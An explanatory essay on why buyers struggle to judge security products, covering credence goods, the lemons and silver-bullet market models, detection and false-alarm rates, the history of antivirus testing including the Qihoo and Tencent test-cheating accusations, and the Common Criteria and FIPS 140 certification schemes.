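# How buyers learned to judge security products, and what this means for AI assurance

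## Why buyers cannot judge security products

Security products are the programs and devices that organisations buy to keep attackers away from their computers and data. Antivirus software searches for malicious programs, firewalls filter the traffic that enters a network, and data loss prevention software looks for confidential files being sent out. In a large company, the chief information security officer (CISO) usually chooses these products. The CISO wants efficacy, which means that a product stops or detects the attacks it is sold to stop or detect. Efficacy is the hardest property for a CISO to observe, because a trial shows a product's price, speed and ease of installation but mostly doesn't show how well it protects.

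In some categories of security product, buyers have become better able to compare how well the products protect them, using evidence the sellers do not control. Buyers of tools for keeping artificial intelligence systems safe are now in a similar position to the early buyers of those products, so the history of the older categories has some practical use.

### Credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Phillip Nelson proposed an early scheme in 1970, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) illustrates it with everyday purchases. A driver knows what petrol is without looking, a shopper inspects clothes before paying, and a drinker learns a wine's quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using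 it.

Car repair is the usual example, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyzes it in detail. If the mechanic does too little, the customer knows because the car still does not run. But if the mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, or bills for a part without fitting it, the car runs and the customer does not find out. In the paper's model, the market can keep the mechanic honest only under certain conditions. One is that either the mechanic is liable for a failed repair or the customer can check what work the mechanic did, which is why customers have long been advised to ask for the replaced part.

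A security buyer is in a worse position than the driver. A company whose firewall lets an intruder through may find out months later, or never. The company also cannot predict with confidence which attacks it will face, so it is unsure what protection it needs as well as what protection it got.

A company's own breach record is weak evidence of how well its security product works. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company faces a 10% chance each year of one serious attack, and owns either a strong product that stops 90% of such attacks or a weak one that stops 50%. The chance of a year without a breach is 99% with the strong product and 95% with the weak one. After one such year, a CISO who began by thinking the two products equally likely should put the chance of owning the strong one at about 51%. Reaching 90% confidence would take 54 years in a row without a breach, and by then the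 vendor will have changed the product and attackers will have changed their methods. A breach is more informative, since it lowers the chance of owning the strong product to one in six, but it comes too late to help with the purchase.

Buyers also learn little from testing a security product at home. Ian Grigg's *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) compares a burglar alarm with a gate. The owner can test the gate by kicking it, but checking that the alarm sets and resets with the right beeps does not show whether it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test the alarm would help only if the burglar were competent, honest and typical, and even then a different burglar would look for different gaps. Grigg borrows a joke from the computer scientist Gene Spafford about how hard it is to test a box whose light is supposed to come on when a unicorn is in the room.

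Grigg also writes down the sum that a rational buyer would like to do. If an attack costs C and happens with probability p, the expected loss is Cp. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s is worth

Cp × (S + s − Ss).

If an incident has a 5% probability and would cost a company 1,000,000, a security product that cuts the probability by 50% and the cost by 20% is worth 30,000. Companies do harder arithmetic every day, but they rarely do this calculation because nobody can tell them how much a product would reduce the probability or the cost.

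### Akerlof's market for lemons

When buyers know this little, what happens to the market depends on what sellers know. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes a market where sellers know the quality and buyers do not. Its main example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. To make the argument easier to follow, the example below uses round numbers that are not Akerlof's.

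Suppose that a good security product costs 200 to supply and a bad one 100, and that buyers value them at 240 and 120. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, the good one for something between 200 and 240 and the bad one for something between 100 and 120. Now suppose that buyers cannot tell, and that half of the products on offer are good. The expected value of a purchase is

½ × 240 + ½ × 120 = 180,

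and an uninformed buyer will pay no more than that. A seller who has spent 200 on a good product would lose at least 20 on every sale, and leaves. Only the bad products remain. Buyers come to realise this, and the price drops to 120 or less. Every good product that goes unsold would have been worth 40 more to its buyer than it cost to supply.

The result depends on the share of products that are good. If that share is q, buyers will pay up to 120 + 120q, which reaches 200 when q is two thirds. Above that share, good sellers can survive. But they have little reason to stay good, since any of them could switch to the bad product, save 100 a unit and charge the same price. Akerlof's general point is that supplying quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mainly to the group and only slightly to the seller who supplied it.

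In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, no car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p offer them for sale, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will pay at most one and a half times that average, which is only three quarters of p.

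In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson applied the argument to security products and added that the manager who chooses a product is often not the person who suffers when it fails. Managers therefore knowingly buy mediocre products from big suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it, and company lawyers praise the habit as due diligence.

In *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes Secustick, a USB memory stick that, according to its maker, erased its contents after a set number of wrong passwords and had the approval of the French intelligence service. Reviewers at the website Tweakers.net took the stick apart and found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could bypass the password check, and that the data was not encrypted. The stick seems to have disappeared from sale afterwards. Kingston Technology made the same claims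 for a rival stick, and Schneier, who had one on hand, admitted that he could not say whether it was any better. The secure version of such a device costs more, takes longer to build and has fewer features, so it loses sales to insecure versions when buyers cannot tell them apart.

Schneier saw the same thing in larger markets. More than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the ones that were easy to set up and did not annoy people won. Secustick was unusually simple, so a few competent reviewers could expose its flaws. A firewall is far harder to test, and a new version is usually out before the testers have finished.

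### Grigg's market for silver bullets

Grigg accepts that buyers are in the dark. His objection is to the next step, since it does not follow from the buyer's ignorance that the seller is any better informed. A vendor has no private line to the attacker, and a vendor whose business runs on marketing may not need to understand security in any depth. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

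| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary efficient market | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks best) | Silver bullets (security) |

Software engineers use the slang term "silver bullet" for a product whose promoters say it is effective but have no rational way to support the claim.

A market in which neither buyers nor sellers can judge quality works differently from one in which only sellers can. Akerlof considered the case in which both sides hold the same estimates of quality, and found that trade continues at a price reflecting the quality they expect. So good products need not vanish from Grigg's market, but nothing steers buyers towards them, and buyers choose on grounds other than quality.

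Grigg suggests that those other grounds are fear of blame. A breach costs the victim whatever the attacker takes, and the bad publicity may cost even more. Competitors add to that publicity by saying they had a defence the victim lacked. Suppose three firms each own a different one of three products, A, B and C. If one firm is breached, the other two can each point to a product it didn't have. A firm can protect itself from this only by buying all three, so soon every firm has the full set, and it becomes known as best practice. The set then hardly changes, whether or not it works, because a firm that drops a product exposes itself to blame, and a firm that adds a better one forces every rival to either buy it or ridicule it.

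The evidence on either side is thin. Grigg knew of no study that had tested whether sellers are better informed, and said he relied on anecdote. Forrester, a research firm working for Microsoft and the security company RSA, later found that nearly all companies rated their own controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of incidents varied widely. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010), Grigg's reply to Anderson, conceded that this finding fits both accounts, since it confirms only that buyers do not know how well their controls work.

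Each account is probably right about a different part of a product's quality. The maker of Secustick could have known that the stick did not encrypt anything, but no firewall maker can know how its product will fare against a technique that attackers invent next year. A vendor generally knows how carefully it designed a product and how much testing it skipped, but knows much less about what the product achieves in a customer's network.

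The two kinds of market need different remedies. In a lemons market the vendor already has the knowledge, and the remedy is to get it to the buyer or make the vendor bear the cost of hiding it. Akerlof lists guarantees, chains, professional licences and brand names that a firm would not want to damage. In a silver-bullet market the vendor lacks the knowledge too, so somebody has to produce it first. Grigg wants research into better measures of security, less secrecy about defences, and the publication of breaches. He credits a California law, SB 1386, with exposing a stream of incidents that firms had previously hushed up. The law required companies to notify people whose identity data they had lost.

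He distrusts official lists of approved measures because they lock in products that nobody understands. In late 2004, American banking regulators began to insist on "two-factor" logins, which require a second proof of identity. Within a year, before the banks had acted, attackers could bypass these logins through the customer's browser.

*Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons*, a 2024 essay co-written by Mayank Dhiman to revive Grigg's argument, points out that vendors can tune their products to a public test without improving protection. Meanwhile, buyers go by a start-up's investors, its founders' military background, the customer logos on its website and what their own peers say.

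### The Debate Security interviews

Peer advice also features prominently in Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), a study of how buyers choose. Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people individually between April and September. About half were CISOs, and the rest included vendors, company chairs and chief executives, testing organisations and officials. Each interview lasted at least half an hour, and Hubback promised not to attribute remarks. He asked open questions before presenting his hypothesis that the root of the problem was economic.

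Nine in ten interviewees said that security technology had an efficacy problem. None of them cited a common definition of efficacy, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think about how their organisation assessed it. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations never really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% look into it, and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed.

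More than half of the CISOs brought up advice from peers without prompting. About a third mentioned certificates or standards, and about a fifth mentioned penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the guess about the 1% is roughly right, most of that peer advice comes from people who have not tested the product either. Cost is a large part of why buyers don't test. A CISO in telecommunications, whose company does test products in its own laboratories, estimated that each detailed set of tests costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Around two thirds of the participants proposed independent and transparent assessment as a solution.

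These are opinions, and Hubback tested no products. He chose interviewees for their expertise. Most worked in Britain or the United States, and more came from finance than from any other industry. Everyone who saw an efficacy problem agreed with the economic explanation after Hubback suggested it, and his suggestion may partly explain why they all agreed. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for his time, although he kept editorial control. Garrison had an interest in the answer, because the study urges private companies to move towards the assurance standards used in the most secure government environments and names Garrison among the suppliers to those environments.

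The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that experienced people distrust the products around them, but weaker evidence that the products are bad. The interviews also don't show whether Akerlof or Grigg describes the market better. One participant said that engineers at some vendors work on products that will sell because they have seen that more secure ones don't, as Akerlof's model predicts. Another participant, a vendor, did not know which certificates the company held, which fits Grigg's argument that sellers lack information too.

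### Detection rates and false positives

To replace these opinions with measurements, an assessor would need at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of attacks that a product blocks or flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. The assessor needs both because a product can get a perfect detection rate by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by never blocking or flagging anything.

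Even together they mislead anyone who forgets how rare attacks are. Take a product that inspects a million items a day, of which 100 are attacks, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Staff face 10,098 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Changing the two rates has very unequal effects:

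| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 70 | about 100 | 41% |

The product in the last row misses 30 attacks a day and would look bad in an advertisement. But a small team could investigate its 170 alarms, while it could not keep up with the 10,000 that the first product raises.

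In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how false alarms limit software that watches computers for intruders. He assumed a small site producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

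Buyers see false alarms every day, but a missed attack produces no alarm. Buyers who rely on their own experience will therefore tend to favor products that raise few alarms, which fits Schneier's account of which firewalls succeeded. Product reviews have done little to correct this. Schneier complained that reviewers compared firewalls by the number of packets they handled per second, and intrusion detectors by the number of attack patterns on file, because those were easy to count. To measure misses, testers have to send a known set of attacks, and the resulting miss rate may not hold for other attacks.

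### The remedies on offer

Outsiders and sellers can try in several ways to make up for what the buyer cannot see. A laboratory can run competing products against the same attacks and publish the results. An accredited body can certify that a product meets a written standard. A government or an industry can impose a purchase rule, which obliges organisations to own a certain kind of product or to choose from a certified list. A vendor can give a warranty and pay the customer when the product fails. An insurer can charge less to customers whose defences lead to fewer claims. An auditor can go inside an organisation and check whether it does what it says.

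All of these cost money, and whoever pays usually has an interest in the result. The questions for each category of product are therefore who measured what, who paid, and whether buyers got better protection.

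## Antivirus: shared samples, rival labs and rules for testers

Reviewers were comparing antivirus programs by the early 1990s, and vendors, testers and researchers have argued ever since about how to do it properly. Most of those arguments produced something practical: a harmless test file, a shared list of viruses, a pass mark, laboratories that publish scores, and rules for those laboratories. Vendors also sell antivirus software as "anti-malware", because viruses, which copy themselves from file to file, are only one kind of malicious program (malware).

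### Early reviews and the EICAR test file

Reviewers need viruses to test antivirus products, and in the early years nobody checked where reviewers got them. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, recalls visitors to an internet forum asking strangers for viruses so that they could test products. Some collections contained text files, scraps of source code and viruses that had never worked. Good products lost marks for not flagging these files, so some vendors made their products flag files they knew were harmless.

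Harley, who wrote for the antivirus vendor ESET, also revisits a 1993 magazine article about two invented products, WonderScan and GrottyScan. The article listed ways a reviewer could make WonderScan, the better product, look worse, such as switching off some of its features or skipping any component that GrottyScan lacked. It also described a real product that one reviewer had called the best on the market, even though it raised too many false alarms to be usable.

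Other reviewers tested products on simulated viruses. In 2000 a group of researchers objected in an open letter that such tests reverse the results, because a simulated virus is not a virus and a product that correctly ignores it loses marks.

Users can check that an antivirus product is installed and running without releasing a live virus. The European antivirus organisation EICAR offers a harmless file of 68 printable characters, and many vendors agreed that their products would react to it as if it were a virus. Abrams (1999) explained to customers that the file's purpose was to verify an installation. Testers use it in the same way. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, describes scanning the file as one of the first steps when the testing body Virus Bulletin sets up a product in its lab. Harley complains that some reviewers have nevertheless used the file to compare products. A product's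 reaction to the file shows that it is running, but not how well it detects real viruses.

### The WildList

Real viruses could mislead reviewers too. More than 10,000 existed by about 1997, but most were what researchers called "zoo" viruses, which sat in researchers' collections and had little chance of spreading. Sarah Gordon, then at IBM's research centre, pointed out in *What is Wild?* that a count of detected zoo viruses does not measure how well a product handles the few viruses a user is likely to meet. Users still tended to choose products by that count.

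According to Kaspersky, the antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in July 1993 to track the viruses that were actually spreading. Volunteers around the world sent in reports, and a virus joined the main part of the list once two of them had reported it. The WildList (1995) excluded rumours and counted only incidents in which the volunteer had received and identified a sample. By 1996, Virus Bulletin and the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), an American company that certified antivirus products, were basing tests on the list (Wells, *The WildList*, 1996).

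Testers used the WildList as an agreed list of the viruses a product must detect. No single vendor controlled it, but vendors as a group had a large influence on it. Many of the reporters in The WildList (1993) made antivirus products, among them Alan Solomon and Eugene Kaspersky, and vendors knew mainly about the infections that customers brought to them. Gordon explained how this could distort the list. Suppose two viruses are equally common, and every product removes the first cleanly, but one product damages files when it removes the second. Customers will call for help mostly about the second virus, so it's more likely to reach the list.

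The list was also slow. A virus could take two or three months to appear on it, and NCSA then tested products against a two-month-old version to give developers time to catch up. A rival scheme, Checkmark, used a three-month-old version.

Gordon found that some products with an NCSA certificate should not have passed, and visited the NCSA lab to find out why. One reason was that NCSA had not yet made enough copies of polymorphic viruses, which scramble their code differently each time they spread. A product that detects one copy may miss the next, so testers need many copies of each virus. NCSA staff told Gordon that fixing this was a top priority.

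The internet eventually made the delay intolerable. In 2007 researchers from almost all the antivirus companies met a few testers in Reykjavik. One participant reported that almost everyone there agreed the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects users (*The WildList is dead, long live the WildList*, 2007).

### The VB100 award

Virus Bulletin, a British publisher and testing body that shares its origins with the vendor Sophos, had meanwhile made the WildList the basis of its VB100 award. Under the *VB100 Procedures*, a product won the award if it detected everything on the list and raised no false alarms on a collection of clean files. It had to detect the malware both on demand, when the user starts a scan, and on access, when the computer opens a file. A vendor could not withdraw a product once Virus Bulletin had accepted it for testing.

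The best-known round, in early 2008, tested products on Windows Vista with its first service pack. The trade publication eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed. The tester's own *VB100 comparative review* (Hawes, 2008) reports 19 failures and 18 passes, plus three products that could not be made ready in time. Of the 19 failures, eleven were only for missing malware on the list, two were only for false alarms, and six were for both.

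Some well-known products failed narrowly. McAfee's missed a single sample of Virut, a polymorphic virus, and BitDefender's missed two while scoring almost perfectly elsewhere. Hawes had made this round harder by adding many more copies of the polymorphic viruses. Some of the failures came from shared detection engines. Webroot's product used Sophos's engine and missed the same two Virut samples, and BullGuard's shared an engine with BitDefender's and also missed two. Kingsoft's passed despite missing a surprising number of worms, because none of those worms was on the list.

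A buyer who took the results as a ranking would therefore have preferred Kingsoft to BitDefender for no good reason. eWeek quoted Paul Roberts, an analyst at The 451 Group, who made that comparison and also complained that Virus Bulletin's test mostly scanned stored files. This suits products that search for signatures, the known patterns of particular malware. Products that watch for suspicious behaviour got less credit, even where they protected the customer better. Roberts thought that such certificates had helped to keep the signature method in use.

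Virus Bulletin later replaced the all-or-nothing rule, first with small tolerances, in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, and then with the grades that Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explain:

| VB100 rule | Malware used | Detection needed | False positive rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WildList | 100% | 0% |
| Version 1.2 | WildList | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Current | Mainly threats that Virus Bulletin has met recently | Graded, with A+ from 99.5% | 0.05% |

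For 100,000 clean files, the limit has risen from no false alarms to 10 and then to 50. The new rules end the absurd practice of failing a product over one sample, but a certificate now covers a much wider range of results. Virus Bulletin warns that a grade C product, which in its example detects 87.34% of the malware, may protect its user as well as one graded A+, because its other defences may stop what the file scanner misses. It tells buyers not to use the VB100 to compare products.

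Virus Bulletin used to test one desktop product per vendor for free, but vendors now pay for their tests. It still publishes bad results unless a technical fault or unfair conditions spoiled the data.

### From stored files to live threats

Buyers who want to know which product is better need a comparative test, in which a lab exposes several products to the same threats and publishes each one's score. Andreas Clementi became interested in antivirus software when a virus infected his computer in 1993, and was dissatisfied with magazine tests that contradicted one another. He and Peter Stelzhammer later published their own tests as AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab that has issued regular public results since 2004, according to its anniversary report (AV-Comparatives, 2024). Its main rival is AV-TEST in Germany, which scores products on protection, speed and usability. The two labs gave buyers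 regular scores from specialists, so buyers depended less on whichever magazine they read.

At first AV-Comparatives also scanned stored files. For a test in February 2009, it froze its malware collection at the start of the month, updated 17 products on the 9th, and counted how many samples each one detected (AV-Comparatives, 2009). Only vendors whose products had detected more than 97% of an older collection could take part.

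Two developments made such tests less informative. One was the amount of new malware. *The Anti-Malware Industry Tries to Save Itself* (Seltzer, 2008) reported that AV-TEST received about 330,000 unique samples in 2005, 872,000 in 2006 and almost 5.5 million in 2007. Even a product that recognised 99% of the 2007 samples would have missed about 55,000 of them. Seltzer concluded that vendors could not keep up by writing signatures faster and would have to detect malicious behaviour.

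A modern antivirus product may block a dangerous web address, look up a file's reputation online, or stop a program once it starts to misbehave. Scanning stored files tests hardly any of these features. In 2009, AV-Comparatives introduced a "real-world" test that exposes the whole product, at its default settings, to active threats. It later replaced its file-scanning test with one that also runs the files.

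AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) shows how a small lab runs a live test. AVLab collects the web addresses of malware from public feeds and from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. It removes duplicates, then runs each sample for nine minutes on a Windows machine without protection, where software applies more than 100 rules to decide whether the file does damage. AVLab then tests each accepted sample against all the products at once. Every test machine downloads the file from its original address through a browser, as a user would. If the product has not reacted by then, the machine runs the file, and nine minutes later the lab examines the logs. AVLab records whether the product stopped the malware before launch, after launch or not at all, and restores every machine to a clean state before the next sample.

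All this takes time, so a live test covers fewer samples. AVLab runs hundreds in a month, while Virus Bulletin can show a product 100,000 clean files because it never executes them. Virus Bulletin argues that a test with 100 clean files will almost certainly show no false alarms, whereas one with 100,000 can distinguish a product that wrongly flags one file in 100 from one that flags one in 10,000. It also argues that most users face common malware, which nearly all products can detect without running it. Neither method replaces the other, because testing with stored files measures a smaller part of the product more precisely.

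AV-Comparatives added two more tests because vendors could raise their detection rates in ways that made their products worse for users. One measures false alarms, to stop vendors inflating their scores with oversensitive settings, and the other measures how much each product slows the computer down.

### AMTSO

Labs and vendors kept quarrelling even as tests improved. Seltzer listed open questions, including whether to test products at default or aggressive settings, how much to use virtual machines, and whether removing malware should count as well as detecting it. Each question had good arguments on both sides. In February 2008, a year after the Reykjavik meeting, vendors and labs announced the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on common standards.

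AMTSO first wrote nine principles, including that a test must not endanger the public, must be unbiased, and should be statistically valid. In 2010 its members adopted guidelines on testing whole products and measuring speed (Prince, 2010, *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*). Through these documents, the industry backed the labs' move to live testing. The documents did not include a procedure for checking whether a particular test had followed them.

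### Qihoo 360 and Tencent

Even a fair test can mislead buyers if the vendor sends the lab a different product from the one users get. On 30 April 2015 AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 of doing this. Qihoo's software had four detection engines, one of them licensed from Bitdefender. According to the labs' statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Ordinary users got the opposite settings. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported that the labs' data suggested the users' settings gave considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

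The three labs withdrew all of Qihoo's certificates and rankings from that year. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and said it would stop taking part in the labs' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

Days later the labs revoked the 2015 awards of a second Chinese vendor, Tencent. Its product had a whitelist of applications that it did not scan, and one of the testers told The Register (2015) that the whitelist seemed to change whenever the labs changed the applications in their tests. The tester thought Tencent had learned of each change from data its software sent back from users' machines. Skipping scans saves time, so a product that whitelists the test applications looks faster in a speed test than it is with other software.

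CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) noted that both vendors had been among the top six in AV-TEST results published that March. A buyer who relied on those results could not have noticed anything wrong. If the labs were right, Qihoo knew that they had tested different settings from the ones its customers had, and the customers did not know this, which is the kind of ignorance Akerlof described. The labs could correct it by comparing the submitted products with the public ones. Virus Bulletin said afterwards that it would impose stricter controls on participants, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*.

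### The AMTSO standard

AMTSO's members adopted a formal standard in May 2018. It is voluntary, and it governs how labs and vendors deal with each other, while leaving the choice of method to the lab. Under the 2019 text, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a public test goes through these steps:

1. The lab notifies every vendor whose product it may include, at least five business days and at most two months before the test begins. A vendor may ask to stay out, but the lab can refuse unless its plan offers that option.
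2. The notice comes with a test plan. In it the lab sets out the purpose of the test, the types of threat, the dates, the product versions, the scoring, and how it will collect and check its samples. AMTSO posts the plan on its website, at the latest when the lab publishes its results.
3. Each vendor decides whether to become a "participant", which costs nothing extra. A participant must tell the lab about any feature that interferes with testing, and about any significant difference between the product under test and the one that customers receive. In return it may check how the lab has configured its product, and may publish comments on the results on AMTSO's website. The products of vendors that decline stay in the test, but those vendors may comment only on their reasons for declining.
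4. After the test, the lab may show vendors the evidence and let them dispute its findings. It may restrict this service to participants or to paying clients. If it does, and only some vendors take part, the published scores must make that clear.
5. The lab's report discloses how the lab funded the test, how it obtained the products, any conflicts of interest, and what other services it sells to vendors.
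6. AMTSO checks whether the lab has followed the standard and posts the outcome next to the plan and the vendors' comments.

In the summer of 2026, the lab MRG Effitas tested eight products under a later version of the standard. Avast and Avira took part as participants, but Microsoft, ESET, Bitdefender and three other vendors did not. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) confirms that the test complied. Those six vendors had therefore not signed a promise that their tested products were the ones customers get. The standard still forbids all vendors, participants or not, from altering a product during a test to influence the result.

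AMTSO has given one example of the problems its rules can catch. In 2018 a review team compared an unnamed lab's endpoint protection test with the draft standard. According to AMTSO, the lab had not properly notified every vendor, and its graphs did not show which vendors had been able to dispute their results. A chart in the report also marked one vendor with a red arrow, although the lab had not tested that vendor's product.

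A test that complies with AMTSO's standard can still be a poor guide, and AMTSO warns that the standard does not assure accurate results. Under AVLab's plan, which follows AMTSO's template, when the lab and a vendor agree that a result is in doubt, the lab may remove the disputed samples, leave the product's results out of the report, or publish them without the product's name. Each option may be fair in a particular case, but vendors dispute bad results more often than good ones, so the published scores will tend to look better than the full set of results.

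### Who writes the rules

Vendors helped write the standard that governs tests of their own products. Of the 15 people listed in the AMTSO working group for the 2019 text, ten came from vendors, including two from Microsoft, and only two from testing labs. Two more worked for AMTSO, and one for AppEsteem, whose chief executive was also AMTSO's president. No customer organisation appears on the list. The testing company NSS Labs went to court over AMTSO's conduct.

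The usual reply is that AMTSO has little power over the labs. Harley, who comes from the vendors' side, stresses that it neither decides who may test nor prescribes a method. The standard also bars vendors from interfering when a lab obtains a product legally, and it commits AMTSO to publicly defending compliant tests against accusations of improper behaviour. Harley argues that labs should answer to their readers, and that a lab that hides its methods and samples probably doubts they would withstand informed scrutiny. Vendors are among the few outsiders able to provide that scrutiny.

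The reply is convincing on accuracy, because a vendor has the skill and the motive to find lab mistakes that lower its score. But no vendor will complain about a mistake that raises its score, and a test that is too easy raises every product's score. The standard gives buyers disclosures to read, but no part in deciding what a lab should measure or how hard the test should be.

Funding makes this worse. AVLab will test a product once for free, but it charges vendors for detailed data and the right to advertise with its certificates. Vendors have little reason to pay for a certificate they didn't win. Harley quotes the researcher Vesselin Bontchev, who thinks the readers of tests should pay for them instead. Harley agrees in principle but doubts many would.

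### Scores near the maximum

About half of the products failed the VB100 in 2008. Leading products now seem to miss so little that labs have trouble telling them apart. AVLab required a score of at least 99% for its top certificate until 2025, and requires 99.6% from 2026. A lab has little reason to raise a pass mark unless many products already clear it. AVLab says it also measures how many seconds each product takes to deal with a threat because this better shows the differences between products.

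Differences this small are mostly noise when a test has only hundreds of samples. On 500 samples, a 99% threshold allows five misses and a 99.6% threshold allows two. Suppose that a product really misses four threats in every 1,000. The chance that it stops all 500 is

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 13%,

so it would get a perfect score about one time in seven. And a product that does stop all 500 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A buyer who prefers a product with 100% to one with 99.6% on the strength of a single test is close to tossing a coin.

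Better products may account for some of the high scores. In the AV-Comparatives anniversary report, vendors including Avast and Kaspersky credit the tests with pushing them to improve, although the lab was giving them an award for 20 years of participation. The choice of samples matters too. Harley points out that testing with malware most vendors already know will not reveal large differences between their products. AVLab takes part of its malware from public feeds, which vendors can also read.

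High test scores have never meant that the organisations using a product stay free of infections. The field evidence for this is old. Gordon observed in about 1997 that companies using certified products still suffered from viruses, but gave no infection rate, and both the viruses and the products have changed completely since then. But even a small miss rate still adds up across a large company. If a company has 10,000 computers and each meets five malicious files a year, a product that stops 99.6% of them will let through 200 files a year, even if those files are no harder to detect than the lab's.

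The tests are most useful for avoiding bad products. Several labs now report whether an antivirus product recognises common malware, how often it raises false alarms and how much it slows a computer down, none of which buyers could reliably find out in 1993. The tests are less useful for choosing among the best products. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test August-November 2025* (2025) covered 17 business products, and a company deciding between the best of them may reasonably choose by price, speed or ease of management.

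## Common Criteria and FIPS 140: certificates required by governments

A company can ignore antivirus test scores, but a government agency often cannot buy an uncertified security product. Two important certification schemes are Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, and FIPS 140, an American standard for the hardware and software that encrypt data. Under both, a lab checks a product against written requirements and the product passes or fails, so buyers get no detection rate or ranking.

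### How Common Criteria works

According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), Common Criteria combines the Orange Book, an American standard from the early 1980s, with a European one, so that a certificate from one country would count in others. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and more than thirty countries now do so.

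In the United States, the demand comes from a federal rule that has required agencies since July 2002 to buy evaluated products for national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the evaluation process. The vendor chooses an accredited commercial lab (there were ten at the time of the review) and negotiates the price. The lab evaluates the product, and government validators check the lab's work before they issue a certificate.

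Patel (2026), a former evaluator at one of these labs, describes the work in *SoK*. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that lists what the vendor claims the product does and specifies which parts the lab will examine. Evaluators then unpack the product, set it up according to the vendor's manual, and test the claims. If the security target lists twelve encryption options and the device offers nine, the vendor has to correct one or the other. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

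The lab examines only what the security target covers, so a vendor can keep difficult issues out of the evaluation by treating them as someone else's responsibility. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network, so the lab probably never tested the network connection.

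### What the evaluation levels mean

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly the lab checked the vendor's claims about a product. At level 1, the lab tests the product against its specification and reads the manual. At level 4, it also studies the design and searches for obvious weaknesses. At level 6, the lab has to establish through its search that the product resists highly capable attackers. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product, because a product can reach a high level even if the vendor claims very little for it.

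The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro examined a version of Windows with a level 4 certificate. According to Janovsky and colleagues' summary of his study, the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent, an assumption that does not hold on the internet.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products certified at higher levels had fewer known vulnerabilities. They matched 5,356 certificates with the US government's database of published vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. The level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). It had a modest relation to their average severity (−0.28), so products with higher levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities. The correlations exclude smart cards, whose makers rarely report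 vulnerabilities to that database. The study had no comparison group of similar products without certificates, so it cannot show whether evaluation improved the products or whether careful vendors chose the higher levels.

### What FIPS 140 can verify

FIPS 140 applies only to the cryptographic module, which is the chip, device or software library that does the encrypting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the scheme with a Canadian partner, and federal agencies in both countries use it when choosing encryption for sensitive information. Here too the vendor hires an accredited lab, which sends its report to the government for review.

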